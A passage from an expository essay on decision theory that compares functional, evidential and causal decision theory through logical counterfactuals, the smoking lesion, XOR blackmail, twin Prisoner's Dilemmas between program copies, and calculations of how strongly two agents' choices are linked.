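Other agents can also punish behavior that the rule causes. Suppose that a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Let P be "if I cross, the bridge blows up". If P is provable, the agent would cross only because it had proved that it wouldn't, which would make the system inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So □P → P, and by Löb's theorem P is provable. The rule blocked one spurious proof but leads to this one, so the agent doesn't cross, although anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic can see that the bridge is safe.

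The chicken rule also doesn't help with the program that always returns "Low", because that program's code doesn't contain the rule. Soares and Fallenstein report that when proof-based UDT evaluates itself, it picks the best policy it can prove anything about. If it could prove that it won't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and so it might choose it. Self-evaluation therefore works like a built-in chicken rule, but this doesn't help someone judge whether another program chose well.

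In the discussion below *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, a commenter suggests that an agent should look for a proof that it wins if a certain decision is provable, and then make that decision, instead of working out the consequences of actions. This avoids statements about actions the agent doesn't take. But this method only distinguishes winning from not winning, and the commenter concedes that extending it to maximising utility is harder.

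### Remaining uncertain about the output

A copy that hasn't finished calculating doesn't know what it will output. It can assign a probability of 1/2 to "this program outputs cooperate" and condition on it, much as mathematicians reason about the consequences of an open conjecture. Cooperating then scores 2 and defecting scores 1, as before. Researchers call this approach logical uncertainty because the copy is uncertain about the result of a calculation, not about the physical world.

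A copy that thinks fast enough to work out that it will defect can no longer compare its options. It gives cooperating a probability of zero, so the formula for probabilities conditional on cooperating requires it to divide by zero.

Hardware can fail, so no agent is completely certain of what it will do, but this uncertainty doesn't give it a sound way to evaluate an action it is unlikely to take. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right would then be evidence of damage, which could have many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left for this reason, its reasoning has gone wrong, because it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

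If hardware can fail, a copy that conditions on a different output ends up considering a hardware failure instead of the logical counterfactual in which the shared program gives that output. If the program defects, a copy that conditions on cooperating will conclude that a particle has hit its own register. The other copy almost certainly still defects, so the payoff from cooperating is about 0.

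Deliberate randomness has the same effect. *Embedded Agency* describes a strategy called epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes each action with some small probability to learn what the action leads to. Suppose that both copies usually defect, but each cooperates at random one time in a thousand. If their random numbers are independent, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, and defecting has 1 + 0.002 = 1.002. These are CDT's figures, and defecting is again better by 1. If the copies use the same random numbers, their moves always match, so cooperating gets 2 and defecting gets 1. A copy can therefore learn from exploration only the result of changing its move in the way the experiment did.

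Another response, counterfactual nonrealism, accepts that logical counterfactuals depend on ignorance. It denies that there is any fact about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can ask what must follow from each one and choose accordingly. Afterwards, all the statements about the other actions are trivially true, and the agent has no further use for them.

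Nonrealism describes deliberation quite well, but it makes an action hard to criticize afterward. An evaluator who knows that both copies defected can't say that cooperating would have been better, because to that evaluator "if they cooperated, each would get 2" is no truer than "if they cooperated, each would get 0". The evaluator has to reconstruct what the copies could have proved before they acted, and two evaluators may disagree about that. Nonrealism also doesn't remove spurious proofs, since an agent can become certain of its action too early and act on that certainty.

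### Supposing different code

Another response is that the agent has imagined the wrong thing. Suppose a robot reads its source code, program A, and then takes action X. Program A doesn't take action Y in this situation, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had some other program, B, and would have read B when it looked at its code. On this view, which its supporters call policy-dependent source code, nobody has to imagine program A returning the wrong output.

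A counterpossible is a counterfactual with an impossible supposition. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that FDT usually doesn't need counterpossibles, because the phrase "my decision algorithm" can be read in two ways. It can refer to the function I actually use, or to whichever function I use in the imagined situation. A different output is impossible on the first reading but possible on the second, because I might have used a different function. Kocurek thinks the second reading suits most people, who have little idea what their decision algorithm is. Schwarz similarly asks why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

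Kocurek allows that the first reading may still be the relevant one for an artificial agent that has access to its own source code and is certain it would run that code whatever the output. FDT was developed with such agents in mind.

These suppositions don't settle the twin case, even when they are consistent. If this copy had run a different program, the other copy would have run it too only if the difference originated on the master disk. The agent no longer has to suppose something impossible, but it still has to choose between supposing a change to the master disk and supposing a change to this copy alone.

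The alternative world may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose a robot has faced many rounds in which going left earned a reward of 10, and now considers going right. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a program that would go right after all that experience. The most plausible worlds containing such a program might be very unusual ones, in which going right is likely to earn 100. The robot would then go right because of conditions in a world it doesn't inhabit. Supporters answer that a logical counterfactual is even stranger, since it requires imagining that a perfect maximiser chooses the worse option, but even if they are right, that doesn't show that the robot's decision would be a good one.

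### Conditioning on the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. It conditions on the decision rule, which avoids some of the errors that come from conditioning on an action. It also avoids impossible suppositions, as long as the agent is unsure which rule it follows.

A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows the difference. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can predict the program perfectly, may send it a message demanding $100 million. She sends it if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program wouldn't pay. The message explains all this.

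Suppose the program receives the demand and conditions on its action. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So EDT recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Now suppose the program compares rules before any message arrives. A program that pays loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million the rest of the time, for an average loss of $100.2 million. A program that refuses does far better, losing $150 million 0.4% of the time, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

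If a twin can find out what its rule does only by deciding, each rule has a probability above zero, so conditioning on the rule favours cooperating. An agent that has already traced its code to the end gives the rule it doesn't follow a probability of zero, so it has to divide by zero again when it conditions on that rule. Conditioning on the rule can therefore replace a logical counterfactual only while the agent is uncertain about its own output.

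### Which machines run the same function

Someone who accepts logical counterfactuals still has to decide what changes along with the program. Exact copies clearly do. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose programmer used a different programming language or disguised the code. Their proof-based version of UDT doesn't need a separate method for this if a proof about the payoff exists, because that proof would have to identify every copy and variant.

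*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that there may be no fact about whether two devices run the same algorithm. It compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators do the same sums in different notation. If they use it as we do, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each correct answer. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases, so whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on its users' customs, and it would be odd for the right decision to depend on that.

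Defenders of FDT can reply that the theory needs the two outputs to depend on the same calculation, whether or not we call the algorithms the same. If 2 + 2 were 5, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show −5, whatever anyone took the minus sign to mean.

In the twins' case, suppose the technician crosses two wires on the second machine, so that it cooperates when the program outputs "defect" and defects when the program outputs "cooperate". We don't have to decide whether the second machine still runs the same algorithm. The copy on the first machine gets 0 if the program outputs "cooperate" and 3 if it outputs "defect". Under FDT, that copy therefore defects.

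This seems to answer the calculator example, but it assumes that we know which steps to hold fixed. We imagined a different sum and kept the step that adds the minus sign. Now consider a third calculator that looks up its answers in a printed table. It is unclear whether its display would change if 2 + 2 were 5. Perhaps it would if whoever wrote the table did the sums, but the calculator itself does no addition. The same problem arises for programs that reach the same answer by different methods. Knowing that they compute the same function doesn't solve it, because we are asking what happens when that function has a different value.

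Schwarz notes that supposing FDT recommends something different also changes the choice of everyone who has ever used FDT to face that problem. In his example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to think his father followed FDT when facing exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children.

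It is also unclear whether the supposition changes FDT's recommendations for other problems. For example, a copy that supposes its program cooperates in this game might also be supposing that the program would cooperate if the payoffs were ten times larger. Schwarz warns that if the other outputs change too, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

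### The missing theory

Kocurek reports that Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs a more developed account to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since people can often reason about what others predict they will do. But a person can do this by imagining another person's thoughts, which doesn't tell a programmer which variables to change.

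Philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles. Kocurek mentions some that add impossible worlds to the usual ranking of possible worlds by similarity, and others that add mathematical facts to causal models. Formal work continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). However, a decision theory needs more than a logic, because it has to assign probabilities to what follows from the supposition.

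Schwarz doubts that those probabilities would be coherent. A copy that supposes a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the program doesn't produce that output. Under the usual rules of probability, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so the copy should be certain that its supposition is false.

Kocurek answers that when the agent supposes a false mathematical statement is true, it considers a different interpretation of the statement's terms. A theorist can describe these interpretations from outside using ordinary logic and give them probabilities that obey the ordinary rules. This may remove the incoherence, but as Kocurek says, it isn't a complete theory. Agents consider only a few reasonable interpretations out of a vast number of possible ones.

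We also still have no procedure for working out what follows from a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues think this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality, which doesn't yet exist. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which dependencies to assume, keeping the ones that bring the highest utility in typical situations. But the results depend on how we run the trials. A copy will learn to assume that its twin changes too if we change the program on both machines at once, and that its twin stays the same if we change it on only one.

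Some recent work leaves the choice to the modeller. In classical game theory, a player who considers changing its policy assumes that everyone else's stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption in their "embedded equilibrium". The modeller states how the agents' policies depend on one another, and each agent chooses its best response given those dependencies. They show that mutual cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The definition requires the players to agree on how to evaluate counterfactuals, so it can't settle a dispute about whether the twin's policy would change.

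## Checking whether the shared cause works through the choice

To state how one agent's choice depends on another's, a modeller usually starts from a correlation between the two. But an agent should ignore some correlations that have a common cause, as with Cheryl's bananas. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980.

Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Half the population has the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. The smoking rate is 80% among people with the lesion and 20% among people without it. Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of -100.

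Out of 100 people, 50 smoke, and 40 of those have the lesion. Of the 50 who abstain, only 10 have it. The two ways of calculating expected utility therefore give:

| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |
| Intervening | 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

Conditioning favours abstaining by 50, and intervening favours smoking by 10. Neal knows of nobody who thinks the person should abstain, since she would give up a pleasure and still have any lesion she already had. FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does, because a different output from her decision procedure wouldn't change whether she has the lesion.

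The lesion graph has the same shape as the twins' graph. Defenders of two-boxing argue from this similarity that anyone who smokes in the lesion case should also take both boxes. By the same argument, a copy should defect against its twin. To resist the argument, we need a relevant difference between a lesion and shared code.

### The tickle defence

Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells denied that EDT recommends abstaining from smoking. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, their argument is about what an agent knows while deliberating. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, a person can notice the urge (the "tickle") before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

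Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge and 10% of people without it do. Of those who feel it, 7 in 8 smoke, and of those who don't, 1 in 8 smoke. These rates produce the same 80% and 20% as before. In a population of 1,600 people, we would find:

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 700 | 630 | 100 | 90 |
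| Don't feel it | 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 |

A person who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or not. Smoking scores 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining scores −90, so EDT now recommends smoking, by the same 10-point margin as CDT. If she doesn't feel the urge, her chance of having the lesion is 10% either way, and smoking is again better by 10, assuming she would enjoy it as much. Statisticians say the urge "screens off" the act from the lesion.

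An agent may not feel anything so definite. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports Eells's answer that a "metatickle" is always available. In his view, a common cause can affect what a person does only through her beliefs and desires, so knowing those is enough.

This defence is a problem for anyone who likes EDT for cooperating with copies. Eells's reasoning leads an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If it also applied to the twins, a copy could infer its twin's move from its own inclinations. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about that move, so it would defect.

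### When the defence fails

The defence fails if the agent can't detect her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares had to assume such an agent when they formalised the smoking lesion problem. In their version, the lesion determines which of two utility functions she has, and she must choose without knowing which. They call the problem "badly confused", partly because of where the statistics come from. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The 80% figure must therefore describe people who decide differently from the agent relying on it.

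In Neal's version, the lesion affects the decision rule instead of the desire. Everyone knows the facts and wants to smoke, but people with the lesion tend to become causal decision theorists, which leads them to smoke. Their urges don't distinguish them from the others, and a person learns which rule she follows only by deciding, so conditioning on her choice again favors abstaining.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, had dismissed this possibility. He thought a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Eells objected instead that rational people all use the same rule whether or not they have a lesion. Neal points out that careful thinkers have made mistakes about decision theory for decades, so we can't assume that everyone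 who tries to be rational ends up with the same rule.

Neal thinks she should still smoke. If you noticed that people who reason well get cancer more often, you wouldn't try to stay healthy by reasoning badly. This seems right, and it means that how a common cause produces its other effect matters, as well as whether it acts on the agent's deliberation. The lesion causes cancer through a process in the body that has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning about smoking.

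### Code that does the deliberating

Shared code produces both moves through the agents' reasoning. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed explains why the tickle defence doesn't work for two prisoners who share a "mechanism of deliberation". Alice may know her initial beliefs and desires, and her inclination at any point, but she can find out where her reasoning ends only by deciding. Until then, her decision is evidence of her partner's. Likewise, a copy leaning towards defecting can infer that its twin is leaning the same way at the same step, but the remaining steps may still reverse both.

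Neal accepts that EDT and CDT disagree in such cases, but thinks Alice should defect. If prisoners come from several groups, some more cooperative than others, and each plays against someone from her own group, cooperators will do better on average because they mostly come from cooperative groups. Neal answers that a prisoner can't control which group she belongs to. For people who only share a background, this makes the group look much like a lesion. The comparison is more doubtful for exact copies, because the reasoning that would put a copy in the "cooperative group" is the reasoning it is now doing.

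Not everything that two machines share works this way. Suppose the technician installs unrelated programs on two machines, each equally likely to answer "cooperate" or "defect". She fits both machines with output chips from the same batch. In 30% of pairs both chips jam on "cooperate", in 30% both jam on "defect", and in 40% both work. The other machine cooperates 80% of the time when this one does and 20% when this one defects. Conditioning on this machine's output gives an expected payoff of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for cooperating and 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 for defecting, so cooperating looks better.

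But if the chips have jammed, the program's answer never reaches the output. If they work, answering "cooperate" lowers the program's payoff by 1 and doesn't affect the other program's answer. An evidential reasoner can avoid the mistake by conditioning on its program's answer rather than on the machine's output. The other machine then has a 50% chance of cooperating either way, and EDT recommends defecting.

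Levinstein and Soares make a similar point about Murder Lesion, a problem from the philosopher James Joyce. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him scores 10, missing scores −30 and not shooting scores 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of everyone else shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and conditioning on shooting gives it an expected score of about −16.7.

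Levinstein and Soares argue that a lesion can't change what a function returns for a given input, only which function controls the body. They therefore object to modeling the case for FDT with an arrow from the lesion to the output of the agent's decision function. In the version they work out, a hard-wired routine sometimes determines the action regardless of what FDT recommends, and the lesion affects whether that routine tends to shoot or abstain. When the agent follows FDT, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%. Shooting then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so FDT recommends it, even though people who shoot do badly on average. They acknowledge that filling in the story differently may give other answers.

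A predictor can also be more like a lesion than a twin. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent with blue eyes should then take both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on her reasoning.

### XOR blackmail

EDT and FDT agents both cooperate with a twin, but they respond differently to XOR blackmail. ("XOR" stands for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true.) The trading program that received a demand for money faced one version of this problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner may have termites that would cost $1,000,000, and a predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000. As before, the predictor sends the letter only if the homeowner has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay, and an EDT agent pays.

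Suppose 10 of 1,000 homeowners have termites. If all 1,000 would pay if they got a letter, the predictor sends letters to the 990 without termites. They pay $990,000 between them, and the other 10 still lose $10 million to termites. If all 1,000 would refuse, the predictor writes only to the 10 with termites, and the total loss is $10 million. Paying doesn't prevent any of the termite damage. The correlation between paying and having no termites exists only among people who get letters, because the predictor chose whom to write to.

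Under FDT, the homeowner supposes that her decision function returns "pay". Because the predictor modelled that function, this would change which houses get letters, but not which houses have termites. If the probability of termites is t, being disposed to pay costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average. Levinstein and Soares also count the payment in houses with termites, where a payer would get no letter, but this doesn't affect the verdict. CDT also recommends refusing, but it supposes that the letter would have arrived even if she had been going to pay.

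The tickle defence does not help here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, since nothing she learns about her desires breaks the connection that the letter describes. An evidentialist could accept this result because, among people holding a letter, those who pay are much better off. That is true, but it ignores that people with clean houses get letters because they are disposed to pay.

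Updateless EDT refuses to pay, as in the trading program's case, but FDT doesn't need to be updateless to refuse. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT and updateful EDT to disagree about XOR blackmail, although both update on the letter and cooperate with a twin. Someone who tests an agent only on twins can't tell which of these two theories it follows.

### An agent that knows its own case

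The tickle defence assumes that the agent has some knowledge about herself. Sjölander studies what happens if she has all the relevant knowledge. He models the smoking lesion with one equation for each variable. Smoking, for example, is a function of the person's decision theory, her model of the world, the lesion and some background factors. He defines an "agent" as one setting ε of all the background factors. Once ε is fixed, the equations determine everything about her, including the utility U(a, ε) she would get from each act a.

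He defines both EDT and CDT using averages over the population. He proposes a "personal decision theory", under which the agent chooses the act that she expects to give the highest U(a, ε) in her own case. To compare theories, he imagines a policy-maker who can make the whole population follow one of them, and asks which would produce the highest average utility.

Suppose that smoking would make 70% of people better off and 30% worse off, with a utility of 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse. Under CDT everyone smokes and the average is 0.7. Under personal decision theory, each person does what suits her and the average is 1. Sjölander proves that no theory does better than this one, given two assumptions:

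- The agents' models are correct. For a personal decision theorist, this means knowing exactly what her utility would be under each act.
- A decision theory affects utility only through the act it recommends.

The argument relies mainly on the correctness assumption. If each person knows exactly what every act would bring her, she can hardly do better than choose the best one. She also learns nothing from her own choice, so in effect she has a perfect tickle. Sjölander says it makes little sense at this level to distinguish causal from evidential utility.

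The other assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. Personal decision theory and CDT recommend taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to predict two-boxing if the policy-maker enforces CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, a ratio of 0.001 with the usual amounts.

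Sjölander's agents act independently, so he doesn't cover twins. If we extend his comparison to them, the assumption fails again, because a policy-maker who enforces a theory on everyone installs it on both machines. Each copy would get 2 under EDT and 1 under CDT or personal decision theory. But a causal decision theorist needn't accept this comparison as fair, since it changes both programs at once, as changing the master disk would.

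### Shared origin or shared function

Two agents can also behave alike because they separately arrived at the same solution. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If a member of each species played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against the other, their moves might match as reliably as those of two copies, although neither their bodies nor their theories have a common ancestor.

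Under FDT, this is as good a reason to cooperate as being copies, provided both players compute the same function on the same input. Under EDT, a player who hasn't finished reasoning can treat her conclusion as evidence of where such reasoning leads, and so of what the other player will conclude. Neither ancestry nor function matters in itself for EDT. CDT recommends defecting whether or not the players are copies.

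Origin can matter to a causal decision theorist who can commit in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, because this causes the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't prevent cancer. If we made a similar offer to the program on the technician's master disk before she copied it, its commitment to cooperate would cause both copies to cooperate. The two species never have such an opportunity, because a commitment by one player would not affect the other at any point.

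Whether the correlation works through the choice seems to depend more on the programs' function than on their origin. Two programs with a common ancestor may share thousands of lines of code and still decide by different routines, if someone has rewritten that part of one. The code they share might make them log errors in the same way, but that gives neither a reason to cooperate. Origin is still very useful evidence, because the technician can confirm that two machines have the same program by comparing their disks, without knowing what the program does.

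Convergence is harder to rely on. Copies match on every input, but programs with separate histories may match only when the task has one clearly best answer. Two chess programs will both find a checkmate in one move but play different openings. Careful people disagree about whether to cooperate with a twin, as Hofstadter's friends did, so agreement on easier problems is weak evidence that two programs will agree on this one.

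### A test for new cases

*Egan and Agents* proposes a way to detect when EDT would mislead an agent, in which we take a feature that is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them and hold it fixed as a hypothesis. *Egan and Agents* applies this to Newcomb cases generally. In the smoking lesion, smoking is better by 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion. But for the twins, defecting is also better by 1 whatever the other copy does, so holding the feature fixed doesn't separate shared code from a lesion. Three questions do:

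1. Could the agent get the same news before choosing? If its urges, beliefs or eye colour already tell it everything its choice would, it should use those and ignore the correlation with its choice.
2. Does its reasoning control its action in the cases that produce the correlation? If a jammed chip or a hard-wired routine produces the matches, they say nothing about what follows from its reasoning.
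3. If its reasoning reached the other answer on this input, would the thing it cares about be different? The twin's move would, because the twin carries out the same reasoning, and so would the forecast of a predictor who modelled that reasoning. The lesion and the termites would not.

If the answers are no, yes and yes, the correlation works through the choice, and both EDT and FDT take it into account. A causal decision theorist will object that the last question already assumes a logical counterfactual, and will still ask whether the action causes the difference.

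## Measuring a partial link and calculating with it

Exact copies always make the same move, but most pairs of agents are only similar. Two programs may be successive versions of one design, or two people may have had the same teacher, so their moves match often but not always. If an agent takes this correlation into account, its choice to cooperate depends on how strong the correlation is.

### From match rate to link strength

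The match rate is how often two agents take the same action. Call it p, and assume for now that it is the same whichever action this agent takes. If this agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability p, which pays 2, and otherwise defects, which pays 0. If this agent defects, the other defects with probability p, which pays 1, and otherwise cooperates, which pays 3. So:

expected utility of cooperating = 2p

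expected utility of defecting = p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when 4p > 3, or when the match rate is above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that matches you 90% of the time, and the formulas support this, giving 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. At a match rate of 70%, they give 1.4 and 1.6, so defecting is better.

The match rate is often different for the two actions, so it is safer to use two probabilities. As before, let q₁ be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, and q₂ the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. The link strength is q₁ − q₂. Cooperating scores 2q₁ and defecting scores 1 + 2q₂, so:

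advantage of cooperating = 2 × (q₁ − q₂) − 1

Giving up 1 to cooperate is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the other agent's cooperation, which is worth 2, by more than 0.5. When a single match rate p applies to both actions, q₁ is p and q₂ is 1 − p, so the link strength is 2p − 1. This exceeds 0.5 exactly when p exceeds 0.75.

The threshold depends on the stakes. For Lewis's thousand dollars against a million, a link strength of 0.001 is enough, which corresponds to his figure of 50.05%.

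The link strength alone determines the better move only because cooperating lowers an agent's score by 1 whatever the other agent does. If defecting against a cooperator scored 4 instead of 3, the better move could differ between two cases with the same link strength of 0.6. When q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0, cooperating would score 1.2 and defecting would score 1. When q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0.4, cooperating would score 2 and defecting would score 2.2.

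### High match rates without a link

Suppose two unrelated programs each defect at random 95% of the time. In 10,000 games, we would expect these results:

| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| This program cooperates | 25 | 475 |
| This program defects | 475 | 9,025 |

The other program cooperates in 25 of the 500 games in which this one cooperates, and in 475 of the 9,500 in which this one defects. Both rates are 5%, so the link strength is zero, and cooperating scores 0.1 while defecting scores 1.1. The programs match in 9,050 games, but putting that 90.5% match rate into the formulas would wrongly give 1.81 for cooperating and 1.19 for defecting.

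The mistake was to assume that the match rate is the same for both actions. These programs match 95% of the time when this one defects but only 5% of the time when it cooperates. Their overall match rate is high because defecting is common, so it isn't evidence that one program's move depends on the other's. To measure a link, an evaluator has to see both actions and compare the rows of the table. If a program has never cooperated, its upper row is empty and q₁ is unknown, even if the programs have always matched.

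We can work out how high the match rate would have to be for programs like these. Suppose that 5% of the programs in a library always cooperate and 95% always defect. A technician puts the same program on both machines in half of her pairs and picks the two programs separately in the other half. The other machine is certain to match in a copied pair, and in any other pair it has a 5% chance of cooperating whatever this machine does. So q₁ is 0.525, q₂ is 0.025, and the link strength is 0.5, which is the share of copied pairs. The match rate is 95.25%. Among programs that defect this often, a match rate of 90% is therefore poor evidence for cooperating.

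### Copies that draw separately

Suppose both machines run the same program, which cooperates with probability θ, and each machine draws its own random number. Anyone who knows θ will find no link between the moves, as with the two unrelated programs. But if a copy doesn't know θ, its own move is evidence about θ.

Suppose the copy considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its average chance of cooperating is 1/2, and the chance that both it and its twin cooperate is the average of θ², which is 1/3. If the copy cooperates, the chance that its twin also cooperates is therefore 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. By symmetry, if the copy defects, the chance that its twin cooperates is 1/3. Cooperating scores 4/3 and defecting scores 5/3, so a copy that conditions on its action should defect. The link between their actions is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is too weak to make cooperating the better choice.

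The answer changes if the copy thinks θ is equally likely to be 5% or 95%. Its own cooperation is then strong evidence for the higher value. The twin cooperates with probability 0.905 if this copy cooperates and 0.095 if it defects, so cooperating scores 1.81 and defecting scores 1.19. The unrelated programs seemed to have these same figures, and the match rate is again 90.5%, but this time the link is real for the copy, with a strength of 0.81. A technician who knows which value of θ she installed would still measure a link of zero.

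The link strength therefore depends on what the person measuring it doesn't know, as well as on the two machines. For copies that draw separately, with μ as the average value of θ:

link strength = (variance of θ) ÷ (μ × (1 − μ))

As a copy learns more about its own program, the variance and the link both shrink, which is also how the tickle defence works. If the copy starts with all values equally likely and has watched its program make n moves, the link strength is 1/(n + 3), which is 1/3 at the start and 1/10 after seven moves.

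The calculation is simpler when the agent chooses the rule. If both machines cooperate with probability θ, each loses 1 with probability θ and gains 2 with probability θ, which raises its expected payoff by θ, to 1 + θ. The best rule is therefore to cooperate every time, whatever the copy believed about θ beforehand. FDT and updateless EDT both recommend this rule. If the choice changed the rule on this machine only, defecting would still be better, as it is for deterministic copies.

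Conditioning on the action seems to be the wrong calculation here, even for someone who accepts that copies should cooperate. The program's reasoning can determine θ, but each machine then makes its own random draw. The advice to defect is also unstable, because a copy that follows it no longer cooperates at random, and its twin will do the same. Each then gets 1 instead of the calculated 5/3.

### Topper's partly correlated agents

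*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) argues that FDT can use similarities between agents that are not exact twins. If two agents' decisions are "80% correlated", an FDT agent that supposes its function returns "cooperate" assigns an 80% chance to its opponent cooperating. Topper's payoffs are three times the standard ones plus 1, which leaves every comparison the same. In standard units, the expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so FDT cooperates.

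However, Topper allows a figure like 80% to mean the chance that two agents act alike, how sure exact twins are that they are twins, or the rate at which twins follow a shared random strategy. These meanings give very different links. The table assumes that an opponent who isn't a twin always defects, and that the players know the rate of any random strategy.

| Meaning of 0.8 | Chance the other cooperates if I cooperate | Chance the other cooperates if I defect | Link strength | Better action |
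|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two agents act alike 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Cooperate |
| This agent is 80% sure that the other is its twin | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Cooperate |
| Both cooperate at random 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Defect |

A statistician might read "80% correlated" as a correlation coefficient of 0.8. When two agents cooperate equally often overall, the coefficient equals the link strength. If both agents cooperate half the time, a coefficient of 0.8 means a match rate of 90%.

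Topper also tested FDT in a simulated population of 10,000 agents, who met in random pairs to play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. A third followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Before each game, each player received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents combined this signal with each type's share of the population to work out which type they were probably facing. They also assumed that any FDT agent with the same signal would make the same move.

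In the first generation, this led the FDT agents to cooperate when the signal was "FDT" and to defect otherwise. Their average payoff, in standard units, was 1.93, compared with 1.70 for the defectors and 0.70 for the cooperators. High scorers tended to multiply and low scorers to die off, and the FDT agents came to dominate the population.

The link strength here is the chance that an opponent mirrors an FDT agent's response to the signal "FDT", which happens only if the opponent is also an FDT agent and has received the same signal. When the three types are equally common and signals are 90% accurate, the link strength is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above one half. At 65% accuracy it is only 0.42, so FDT agents start by defecting. But once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, the signal "FDT" is right 79% of the time, and the link strength rises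 to 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51. At 60% accuracy, it is still only 0.45 at that stage. This fits Topper's runs, in which the FDT agents always defected when accuracy was 60% or less and became dominant from about 65%.

How often a signal is right depends on the share of each type as well as the signal's accuracy. If only one agent in 100 followed FDT and the other two types were equally common, a signal with 90% accuracy would be right only about 15% of the time when it indicated FDT.

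Topper acknowledges an oddity in how the simulation treats similarity. When everyone in the population follows FDT, an agent is certain of its opponent's type but still defects if it receives the wrong signal. Ideally, agents with the same beliefs would act alike, however they reached those beliefs.

In the simulation, FDT agents are also told which other agents share their decision function. Topper calls finding such dependencies in raw data the biggest open problem for FDT. Measuring the link strength doesn't solve it. The two machines with faulty output chips had a link strength of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but none of it came from their programs' answers.

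### Similarity as shared information

Some researchers have given agents a single similarity score. Meulemans and colleagues instead define similarity through the beliefs that their agents hold about whole universes. Write λ for a universe, π for the agent's policy in it, and ν for the environment, including any other agents. The agent's prior, w, gives each universe a probability. The "degree of functional similarity" in a universe is

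S = log [ w(λ) ÷ (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

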